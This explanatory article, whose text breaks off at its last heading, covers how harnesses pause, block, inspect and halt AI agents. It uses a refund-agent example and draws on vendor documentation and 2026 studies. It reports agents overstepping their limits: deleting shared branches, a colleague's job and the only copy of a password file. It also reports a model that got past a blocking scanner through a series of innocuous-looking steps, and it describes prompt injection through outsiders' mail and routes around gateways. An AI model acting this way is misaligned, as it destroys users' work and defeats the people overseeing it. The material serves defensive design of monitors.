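# Pausing, inspecting and halting AI agents while they run

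## How an agent runs and what it means to interrupt it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Each tool call requests an action outside the model, such as running a command, looking up a customer or sending an email. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the end. Some tool calls move money or destroy data, and nobody can watch every call of an agent that works for hours, so developers build systems that interrupt agents automatically. Such a system examines what the agent has done so far and what it is about to do, then lets the run continue, refuses the next action, pauses the run until a person has reviewed it, or ends it.

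A single tool call rarely shows whether it is harmful, because the danger often depends on facts that aren't in the call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) observes that a bank transfer can be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee's details, and a deletion because it lacks approval.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which developers call the harness, carries out the actions. The harness starts by sending the model a text containing the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the output is a request, the harness makes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the lengthened text back to the model. The cycle repeats until an output contains no request. Anthropic's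 *How the agent loop works* and Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describe essentially this cycle for two different products.

The text grows with every call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could make hundreds of calls in response to one user message. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far. A check that reads only the model's current text can therefore lose the start of the run, so it needs its own record. Anthropic's software lets developers attach hooks, which are their own functions that the harness calls at set points in the loop. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists a hook that runs just before the text is shortened and can archive the full transcript.

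The important part of the loop for interrupting an agent is the gap between the model requesting an action and the harness carrying it out. If the model requests a refund, for example, no money moves until the harness carries out the request. This gap is an intervention point, a place in the loop where outside code can inspect the run and change what happens next.

### A refund in six steps

Suppose a shop has a refund agent with tools to read mail, read customer records, issue refunds and send mail. An employee tells it that a customer says she was charged twice for order 1182, and asks it to refund the duplicate. A run without trouble might go like this.

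| Step | Tool call | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's mail | She writes that the shop took $80 twice | None |
| 2 | Read the customer's record | Two charges of $80 to one card, a minute apart, and no refund | None |
| 3 | Read older mail about the order | No colleague has answered her yet | None |
| 4 | Refund $80 to that card | The payment system confirms | $80 leaves the shop |
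| 5 | Read the customer's record again | Two charges and one refund | None |
| 6 | Send the customer a mail | Sent | The customer has a written confirmation |

The model then writes a short closing message with no tool call in it, and the run ends.

A side effect is a change a tool call makes in the world that outlasts the run. If the shop's server crashed after step 4, the text of the run might be lost, but the $80 would still be gone. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 have no side effects, so repeating them would only take time. Repeating step 4 would cost the shop another $80, unless the refund tool is idempotent, meaning that the action has the same effect whether the harness carries it out once or several times.

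A harness often relies on a tool's developer to declare whether the tool has side effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, defines labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is idempotent (safe to repeat) and whether it deals with the world outside a closed system. By default, a tool without labels is treated as one that writes, may destroy, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside. Every label is only a hint, however, and may be wrong. Anthropic explains that its harness can run read-only tools at the same time but runs tools that change something one after another, and that it treats a custom tool as read-only if the developer labels it that way. A refund tool mislabeled as read-only could therefore issue two refunds at once.

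### What the agent's situation looks like at step 4

Taken alone, the call at step 4 consists of a tool name, an amount and a card. Thousands of proper refunds look exactly like it. To judge it, one needs the runtime context, which is the history of the run together with the present state of the systems the agent can affect. At step 4 of the refund run it contains:

- the employee's instruction;
- the calls of steps 1 to 3 and their results, so the complaint, the two charges and the unanswered mail thread;
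- the request that now waits for the harness, $80 to the card in the customer's record;
- the state of the payment system and the mailbox at this moment, whether or not the agent has looked at them recently.

The last item is easy to forget because it usually agrees with the history. Suppose a clerk noticed the double charge and refunded it by hand just after step 2. The history would still show two charges and no refund, but the payment system would show the refund, and issuing a second would be a mistake. The history matters just as much. If the agent had taken the card number from the mail at step 1 instead of from the record at step 2, the payment system might look normal even though the money went to a stranger.

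The final answer cannot replace the history either. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example of two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs end in the same correct answer, although one skipped the retrieval calls, so a check on the answer alone would pass both.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) makes this precise by proving that if two histories look identical to a check but require different verdicts, no check that sees the same data can get both right. Trimming the data can therefore remove a distinction the check needs. For example, if the record of approvals omits the order number, a check can't tell an approval for order 1182 from an approval for order 1183.

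Real software gives a check only part of the runtime context. Anthropic's documentation lists the inputs to a hook in its coding agent Claude Code, including a session identifier, the current working directory, the permission mode and the location of a transcript file. The harness writes the transcript with a delay, so it may lack the newest messages when the check runs. The inputs don't include the state of outside systems, so a check that depends on whether a clerk has already refunded order 1182 has to query the payment system.

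### Inspect, block, pause, halt

The oldest protection for language models is the input filter, which checks the text given to a model before the model acts on it. In a toy example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a customer-support agent turns away maths homework before the main model starts. An input filter could check the employee's instruction in the same way, but it would correctly find nothing wrong, because at that point nobody has proposed a refund to any card. Judging step 4 requires a monitor, which is a rule set or model that examines a run and decides whether to interrupt it.

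Monitors are much older than agents. Computer scientists have studied them since about 2001 under the name runtime verification, in which a separate program watches a running one and reports whether it satisfies a stated property, for instance that a web server hands out a document only after the user has logged in. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace (a record of the execution so far) and yields a verdict. Strictly speaking, runtime verification covers only detection, and reacting to a violation is an extension. Sokolsky, Kannan and colleagues, in *Steering of Real-Time Systems Based on Monitoring and Checking*, worked on one such extension, in which outside code changes a system's behaviour once it departs from its requirements. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime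 Enforcement*, distinguishes adaptation, where the monitor may let a violation happen and then limits the damage, from enforcement, where it sits between the program and the world and prevents the violation. Holding the refund until a check has passed is enforcement, whereas alerting the accounts department after step 4 is adaptation at best. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of newer work on agents, also classifies blocking unsafe actions as enforcement, separate from verification. Some properties cannot be enforced by a monitor, which matters when writing rules.

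Now let the refund agent reach step 4, and let the harness consult a monitor before it pays.

Inspecting a run means examining its history and state, which a machine or a person can do. The monitor reads the results of steps 1 to 3, queries the payment system and compares the card numbers. Inspection alone changes nothing. The refund must wait for a synchronous check to finish, but an asynchronous check runs alongside it and may report after the money has gone. Anthropic says that its own asynchronous hooks cannot block or modify a call, since the agent has already moved on.

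To block is to refuse one tool call while the run continues. The harness does not make the payment, and it returns a refusal to the model in place of the result. According to Anthropic, its model Claude then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The refund agent still has its other tools, so it might ask the employee for help, or it might mail the customer that her money is on its way, which would now be false. After a block at step 4, the refund request stays in the history although the payment system contains no refund, which is why Ferrando insists on recording attempts and completed effects separately.

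Pausing a run stops it from advancing but keeps its state so that it can resume. During the pause, the model receives neither a payment confirmation nor a refusal, so it produces nothing and no misleading mail goes out. In OpenAI's software for building agents, the harness records an interruption in place of the tool call and gives the application a saved state. A person or a policy approves or rejects the call, and the same run continues from that state. OpenAI's example, a support agent that tries to cancel order 123, is close to the refund agent. If the shop clerk approves the refund agent's call after lunch, step 4 happens as the agent requested, an hour late.

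Halting ends a run for good. Steps 5 and 6 never happen, and if the customer does deserve her $80, somebody has to start a new run or pay her by hand. Halting before the harness sends the payment prevents the refund, while halting one step later leaves the refund in place and the customer without an explanation. Halting doesn't require judging the runtime context, either. Anthropic's harness accepts a cap on the number of turns, where a turn is one round of model output and tool calls. In its example of an agent repairing failing software tests, a cap of two turns would stop the run after the agent had read the code but before it had changed any.

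Products use other words for these responses, and few offer all of them at every intervention point. An Anthropic hook that fires before a tool call can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". "Deny" blocks the call, and "ask" lets the user decide. "Defer" in effect pauses the agent by ending the turn so that the application can resume the call later. A separate field stops the agent entirely. The design of Ferrando's AgenticRV, a framework for attaching monitors to agents, can accommodate pausing, aborting and compensating for an action, but the intervention points in version 0.1.0 support only allowing, logging, blocking and replacing a call.

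### False alarms and misses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this sort that OpenAI uses internally. After a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI suspended access to it and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it unfolds. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and lets it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection.

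Two numbers describe that trade. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Kekatos and colleagues provide real counts, though of whole runs rather than single actions. They replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through a monitor with five general rules. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads.

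| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs (the attack succeeded) | 1,354 | 577 | 1,931 |
| Harmless runs (no attack) | 36 | 87 | 123 |

The miss rate is 29.9% (577 of 1,931) and the false alarm rate is 29.3% (36 of 123). With so few harmless runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. The table leaves out the 4,749 runs in which an attack failed.

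These rates are poor, and Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules good enough to pick out runs for human review but not to block anything. Each rule required an approval earlier in the run before a risky action, but AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type regardless of what came before it. In the banking portion of the benchmark, which is the closest to a refund agent, it caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

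Neither rate measures how early the monitor raised the alarm. Of the 1,354 harmful runs it flagged, it raised the alarm before the final harmful call in 1,012 and only at that call in the other 342. In those 342 runs, a live monitor could still have prevented the last step if the call had to wait for the monitor's result. The rates also count a trivial miss the same as a disastrous one. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with its new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

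## Why deciding during a run is harder than filtering inputs

An input filter decides once whether to allow or block a single text. A monitor decides again before every tool call, with much more evidence to consider and more possible responses than allowing or blocking.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor's decision as a function that returns one of three verdicts: continue, ask (pause the task for clarification) or stop (block the action). Its inputs are the task, the access policy, the earlier history and the action the agent now proposes. These inputs cover outside systems only as far as the agent has looked at them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds the current state of the environment, any stored memory, the list of people and systems that have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what. It concludes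 that security is a relation between an action and its context, not a property of the action. In the refund run, only this wider set of inputs includes the clerk who pays the customer back by hand after step 2.

| | Input filter | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Examines | One text | The task, the history, the state of outside systems and the proposed action |
| Decides | Before the model acts on the text | Before each tool call |
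| Can answer | Allow or block | Continue, block, pause or halt |
| Decisions in the refund run | One, on the employee's instruction | Six, one for each tool call |

The monitor also has to decide when to intervene. Gu and colleagues mark three points in a harmful run: the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention still prevents the harm. Suppose the customer's mail asks for the money to be sent to a card that isn't in her record. The risk is visible from step 2, once the mail is in the history. Reading her record is still harmless, and asking the employee could settle which card is right. At this stage, Gu and colleagues therefore train their monitor with a higher reward for asking than for stopping. At step 4 the money is about to be sent, and only stopping earns a reward.

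Models built to recognise harmful text do poorly at deciding when to intervene in a run. Gu and colleagues tested monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. Two general text filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, failed to intervene in time in 47% and 76% of the harmful runs, respectively. Four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, prompted to act as monitors, failed in 18% to 22%. Qwen3Guard also flagged about half of the harmless runs, so leniency alone doesn't explain its failures. The filters were designed for a different task, so the result is evidence about the task more than about the filters' quality.

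### The same command can be safe or harmful

The same command in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, can be harmless or damaging depending on the situation. `git push` uploads new code to a shared store called a repository, which is routine if the repository is private to the team but publishes the company's code if it is public. `git reset --hard` returns the files to a saved version and erases any changes the developer hasn't saved in Git, which could be a day's work.

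Neither command contains the fact that determines whether to allow it, so the reviewer has to look that fact up. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the classifier checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination, and checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Each check covers one kind of fact, which the developers had to anticipate. Where the evidence is missing, the classifier must make an assumption. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it treats a repository as private unless the host and name indicate otherwise or the part of the conversation it can read shows that the repository is public.

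*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cases are the norm. One of the authors went through all 45 tasks that attackers plant in AgentDojo and in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, and found a plausible innocent version of each. An agent that transfers $30,000 in portions under $10,000 might be working for a thief, or for a customer who is moving a down payment within her daily limit. A changed recipient on a recurring payment might only mean that the landlord has switched banks. The innocent versions only had to be plausible, and the exercise doesn't show how often they occur. But Ferrando's proof applies to every such pair, so a check that sees only the action will be wrong about one version.

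*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) explains that older programs acted in only a few kinds of situation, so hand-written policies and confirmation prompts were good enough. Whether to delete an email depends on its content, the goal (clearing out rubbish or erasing something sensitive) and whether the account is for work or private use. A general assistant, however, has to handle every combination of these.

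### Permission that nobody spelled out

Even with complete knowledge of the systems, a monitor still needs to know what the user allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

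Anthropic has the classifier interpret permission narrowly. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. This will sometimes interrupt users who meant to give broader permission, and most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined still came from misjudging consent. A broad interpretation can do more harm. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, was casually asked to clean up a folder of five files and deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

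Agents often don't hesitate in such cases, so a monitor can't count on them to raise the question. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 instructions for routine operations work and varied how clearly each one named its target. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% when the target was unmistakable and in 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would hit a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). These tests used small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but newer ones guess too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with more recent models. When the request named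 its target, the agents overstepped in at most 3% of cases. With the broadest requests, Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed an action outside the permitted scope in 31% of cases, and Codex did so in 75%.

The three products' own permission checkers approved many of these actions (54% in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code), and Yang and colleagues then investigated why. Codex's checker did no better with a stronger model, approving 82 of 84 forbidden actions instead of 77. The checkers erred because they lacked evidence, as 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. One request, for example, asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying that only the user's own files were meant. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates for the same actions fell from 67–92% to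 8–26%, and the false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%.

The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately ambiguous. Still, the experiment shows that much of the difficulty comes from instructions that don't settle what the user allowed. In those cases a more capable monitor can only make better guesses. It is better to ask the user, which an input filter that can only allow or block cannot do.

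Clear limits can also get lost during a run. If a user tells Claude Code not to push until she has reviewed the work, the classifier will enforce that. But the limit can disappear if the harness later shortens the conversation and drops her message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold. OpenAI reports a related weakness in the models themselves, which were worse at remembering instructions over long runs until it trained them to do so.

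### Acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

Many safeguards judge actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found this insufficient during internal use of its long-running model in 2026. In one case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, and it openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user.

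OpenAI argues that a safeguard for such models must also ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Its new monitor reads whole runs for that reason. The account shows that such incidents happen but not how often. Earlier models that hit a barrier of this kind would stop and return to the user, so blocking one action was usually enough to end the attempt. With a model that keeps trying, a block may be just one event in a longer attempt that is visible only in the run's history.

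A sequence of steps can also cause harm when nobody is trying to evade anything. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless separately but harmful in combination. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session to be booked for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another includes a note that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A filter that checks each text separately could judge them all correctly and still let the booking through.

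Zhou and colleagues checked this with a language model as the judge. Given only the client's page or only the session's page, the model could not tell the dangerous tasks from safe versions that differed in one fact. Given all the pages, it separated them with a score of 0.88 to 0.92, where 0 means no better than chance. The agents instead saw the pages one after another while doing the work. Those built on open-weight models and on flagship models such as Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, although they nearly always opened the decisive page. Those built on the proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried it out in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations kept the rate low partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone.

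The refund agent could face a simpler version of this problem. Suppose the payment at step 4 goes through, but a network fault causes the agent to receive an error message instead of a confirmation, so it requests the refund again. Each request matches the complaint and the customer's record, but together they pay her $160 for an $80 mistake. The history can also show the monitor that an alarming command is harmless, as when an agent deletes a folder it created ten minutes earlier.

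### The history contains text written by outsiders

By step 4, the history of the refund run includes the customer's words, so a monitor that reads the history reads them too. If her email claims that a manager has already approved a refund to her new card, a poorly designed monitor might count that as an approval. Siu and colleagues insist that text in an email the agent is processing never has the same authority as a command from an authenticated user, whatever the email claims.

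People try to persuade input filters too, but a filter on the user's request deals with only one author. A monitor reads a history that mixes the employee's instruction, the shop's records and strangers' mail, so it has to keep track of who wrote what. The agent also writes part of that history, and its explanations of why an action is safe might sway the monitor even if they are wrong.

Anthropic deals with this by giving the auto mode classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and the results of those calls, where hostile text would enter. In its tests, adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without that material, the classifier can't trace where information came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name,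 the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

A model that judges an agent's actions without seeing tool results can miss many forbidden ones. A command to cancel a job often contains only an identifier, and the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues asked nine models to judge the same cancellations and told them explicitly what scope was permitted. The models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Nobody had planted hostile text in those results, so the experiment did not test the danger of reading them.

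The refund run poses the same dilemma, since a monitor that ignores all tool results can't see the customer's mail or the record that shows which card is hers. In this case, the monitor can query the record directly, provided customers can't edit the card details in it. Many other facts have no such trusted source.

### Repeated decisions in a changing world

Deciding during a run is also harder because the monitor must make repeated decisions while the live system changes. Even a small error rate adds up over the hundreds of decisions in a long run. Facts can change while a paused run waits for a person's approval, so that approval may rest on outdated information. *StateWise* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work from stored notes, whose safety depends on whether the records behind an action are still valid. Stopping midway can also do harm. If a run is halted after it issues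 a refund but before it emails the customer, she may ask her bank to reverse the charge as well.

### What filters and fixed permissions can take off the monitor's hands

Given these difficulties, it makes sense to settle as much as possible before the run starts. When an input filter rejects a request, there is nothing to undo because the agent hasn't acted yet. Filtering also now takes little extra computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the increase at about 1% for its current system, down from 23.7% for the previous one. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the current system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The system judges the reply together with the request, so it isn't purely an input filter, but it still examines a single conversation. It probably helps that the worst requests are harmful because of their content. Detailed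 instructions for building a weapon are dangerous in almost any context, but the harm in issuing a refund depends on the circumstances.

Filters can work during a run, too. Anthropic scans tool results as they arrive and, if one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, adds a warning before the agent reads it. In the refund run, such a scan might catch a crude command hidden in the customer's mail. It would be unlikely to flag a polite request to use a new card, because honest customers write that as well and the scan has no information about what the clerk did.

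Narrow permissions remove the need for some decisions during a run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox limiting which files and servers Claude Code can reach cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, a program outside the sandbox handles all traffic with the code repository. It can refuse a push to any branch except the one configured for the task, so no monitor has to judge which branch the user meant. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a setting in which only pre-approved tools run. It also describes rules that forbid particular actions in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

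Stating limits can help even when nothing enforces them. When Yang and colleagues reran 128 tasks with each of the three agents and stated the permitted scope in the request, no agent acted outside it in any of the 384 runs. The agents also got more done. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state, for example, rose from 25% to 94%. But someone has to know the right limits and write them down before the work begins.

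The shop could build a refund tool that pays only to cards in the customer's record and never returns more than she paid for the order. That would block a payment to a stranger's card without any judgement about the mail, but the agent could still repeat a refund the clerk had already made. The customer paid $160 in total and the clerk has returned $80, so a second $80 refund would stay within the limit and she would get her goods for free. A limit of one refund per order would prevent that, but it would also block the money she is owed if she later sends the goods back. To tell the two cases apart, the shop needs a check that looks up what has already been refunded, and why, when the agent asks to pay.

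## Choosing where in the workflow to intervene

The check for earlier refunds could run at several points, and the choice determines what it can find and what it can still prevent. TanStack's *Lifecycle Boundaries*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI applications, warns developers that if they pause too early, there is no draft to review, and if they pause too late, a tool has already run.

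The harness has several intervention points between those extremes. Two more are outside the harness, one at the edge of the sandbox and one in the system that receives the agent's request.

### Before and after the model writes

TanStack lets a developer attach a function to four phases of each pass through the loop. One of these, `beforeModel`, comes just before the harness sends text to the model. The function can read the conversation, the standing instructions and the names of the available tools, but there is no draft or proposed action to check yet. This phase is a good place to ask for missing information, such as which ticket the agent should work on. The refund agent could pause here if the employee had given no order number, and there would be nothing to undo and no model call to pay for. The phase runs on every pass, so a check here can also read the customer's mail once step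 1 has fetched it.

The `afterModel` phase comes after the model has finished writing and before any tool runs. A check in this phase can read the model's text but not the tool calls it proposes. For example, a refund check might find the sentence "I'll refund the duplicate charge" but not the amount or the card. According to TanStack's detailed description, the software adds tool calls to the conversation only in the next phase, although the overview lists them among the things to judge in this one.

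Checking an agent's text is still useful when that text would end the run. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that corrects agents as they work and examines a text response before the harness accepts it, partly to catch an agent that stops too soon. If the refund agent announced success without having mailed the customer, such a check could send it back to work. The check couldn't prevent a wrong refund, because the closing message comes after all the tool calls.

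### Before a tool call or a batch of calls

A check in the `beforeTools` phase can read the whole request, including every argument, before it has any effect on the outside world. The check can be ordinary code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python functions that test a tool's arguments and the current state of a database before the harness makes the call. For the refund agent, such a function would compare the card with the customer's record and look up the refunds already made. These checks can also raise the share of tasks that an agent completes, because one wrong change to the database can go unnoticed and make the task impossible to complete.

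A model can request several tool calls in one output, so developers must choose between checking each call and checking the whole batch. Strands Agents provides `BeforeToolCallEvent` for individual calls and `BeforeToolsEvent` for batches. Suppose the refund agent requests the refund and the confirmation email together. If a hook pauses only the refund, the Python version of Strands Agents still runs the other calls in the batch, so the customer reads that her money is on its way while a clerk is still deciding. Pausing the batch holds both calls until the clerk answers. A batch check can also detect two refunds for the same order before either reaches the payment system. However, cancelling a batch returns an error to the agent for every call, including the harmless ones.

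Developers can also put the check inside the tool. *Agent interrupts*, from the documentation for another framework, Genkit, describes a command-running tool that pauses only if the command is risky and nobody has approved it. Genkit also supports tools that only put a question to the user, which the model can call when it needs an answer. A refund tool needs access to the payment system anyway, so it could look up earlier refunds and pause when it finds one. Every agent that uses the tool would then get the check, even if its developer forgot to attach a hook.

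None of this helps with actions that take another route. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that the company's tool guardrails, which check calls before and after they run, work only on functions that the developer has defined as tools, not on the built-in tools for running commands, changing files and operating a computer. *guardscope* (2026) compares eight designs for placing a check against 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. A common design is a gateway, which inspects traffic between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The gateway receives the full details of each request sent through it, but the harness can bypass it by starting a tool server on its own machine, and code that the agent runs can bypass it by opening network connections directly. An agent that can run arbitrary commands has many more such routes than the refund agent, which has only four narrow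 tools.

A check before the call also delays every step it covers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step over 277 steps. A monitor that wrote a reason for each verdict, and a question for the user where needed, took 1.57 seconds. Llama Guard 3, which outputs little more than "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. At those speeds, the six-step refund run would last about 22 seconds without checks. Checking every step with the slower monitor would add about nine seconds, and checking only the refund and the mail would add about three.

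### Which calls Claude Code sends to its classifier

Anthropic limits this delay in Claude Code's auto mode by sorting tool calls into three tiers, of which only the last calls the classifier. Anthropic describes them as follows:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and anything the user has explicitly allowed. These calls run at once.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project. They also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
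- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the machine and the starting of sub-agents. The classifier judges these calls before they run.

A user's own settings could keep the commands most able to do damage from ever reaching the classifier, the last tier. Many users, for example, had told Claude Code to allow every command that starts Python, to avoid approving each one by hand. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules and keeps only narrow ones, such as permission to run one particular test command. Anthropic also sends changes to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration, to the classifier even though these files are inside the project.

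For calls in the last tier, the harness sends the pending action and part of the history to the classifier and waits for the reply. It avoids some of these requests by caching verdicts. If the classifier has allowed a connection to a particular server, the harness reuses that verdict until new content enters the conversation.

Under the tiers, ordinary edits are not checked when the agent makes them, so a harmful change can sit in the project until the agent tries to run or publish it or a person reads it. That is tolerable for code under version control, which keeps the old version. A shop using the scheme should not treat edits to customer records the same way, since a changed card number could misdirect a refund minutes later.

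### After a result arrives and before the model reads it

After a tool runs, the harness holds the result before the model reads it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes a denial before the action, which prevents it, from a denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. If the action is irreversible, only the earlier denial enforces anything. Withholding the payment confirmation at step 4 would not bring back the $80, and it might lead the agent to ask for the refund again.

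With reads, by contrast, the harm usually comes from what the model does with the result. TanStack suggests using its `afterTools` phase to ask whether personal data from a search may stay in the conversation, or which record to keep when a lookup returns an uncertain match. If the refund agent found two customers with the same name, a clerk could choose between them before the model continued.

A check at this point can also add to the result. The system in *AgentTether* looks for signs of trouble, such as repeated identical calls to one tool, and appends a correction to the result so that the model reads both together. If a network fault kept the refund's confirmation from reaching the agent, the harness could query the payment system and append a note that a refund of $80 has already gone through. That would probably stop a second request, but the model might ignore the note, as it might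 ignore the warnings that Anthropic adds to suspicious tool results, so the refund tool still needs its own check.

Checking results also delays reads, while a check on side effects can skip reads entirely. The shop could limit the delay by checking only what the agent reads from the customer's mail, where strangers' text enters the run.

### When work passes to a sub-agent

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Suppose the shop now has one agent that reads complaints and starts a sub-agent for each refund. The sub-agent's history begins with an instruction that the first agent wrote. To a monitor that reads only this history, the instruction looks like a user's, so any action it specifies appears authorised.

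Anthropic runs a classifier when an agent delegates work, while the harness can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The classifier can refuse the delegation. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the same checks as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, since hostile text may have hijacked it along the way. If the classifier flags a problem at that stage, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning added. Anthropic's software also checks messages that agents send each other while they work, so harmful instructions sent after the sub-agent starts also get reviewed.

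Checks at the start and end of a workflow can miss everything in between. In OpenAI's software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. If the shop puts its refund check there, the check runs no matter which agent requests the refund.

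The handover between agents is also a natural place to pause. Strands Agents provides `BeforeNodeCallEvent`, which fires before an agent in a team starts, so a clerk could approve a whole assignment at once. This takes one decision instead of one per tool call, but the clerk has to judge the work from a description before any of it is done. In Strands' graph arrangement, where agents start according to fixed dependencies, agents already running when the pause begins continue until they finish, so a pause at one handover doesn't stop the whole team.

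### At the sandbox boundary

A developer can also let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and review only its requests to act outside it. OpenAI's Codex works this way. By default, it can read files, edit a designated folder and run commands locally without network access. Anything further needs approval from the user or, under the Auto-review setting, from a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the usual triggers: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and outside tools whose labels or settings require approval.

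*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| Actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

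Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, whereas Auto-review did so for only three. The proportions depend on the work and on how tightly the developer restricts the sandbox, so another company could get very different numbers. They also don't measure how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

The reviewer isn't shown the other 9,280 actions when they happen. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could misbehave inside the sandbox without Auto-review examining it, and they recommend other forms of monitoring for that risk. The agent could still overwrite somebody's unsaved work inside its folder, for example. Users can also weaken the boundary, as a sizeable minority inside OpenAI did by allowing every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. When routine requests trigger too many reviews, OpenAI recommends adding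 a few narrow exceptions to the sandbox, such as one neighbouring folder or one test command.

The sandbox requires fewer reviews than Claude Code's tiers, because even shell commands run unreviewed if they stay inside it. The refund agent would gain little from this, because refunds and emails have to leave its machine to be of any use, whereas much of a programmer's work can stay in one folder. The shop can still use a sandbox to block every connection except those its four tools need.

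### In the system that receives the request

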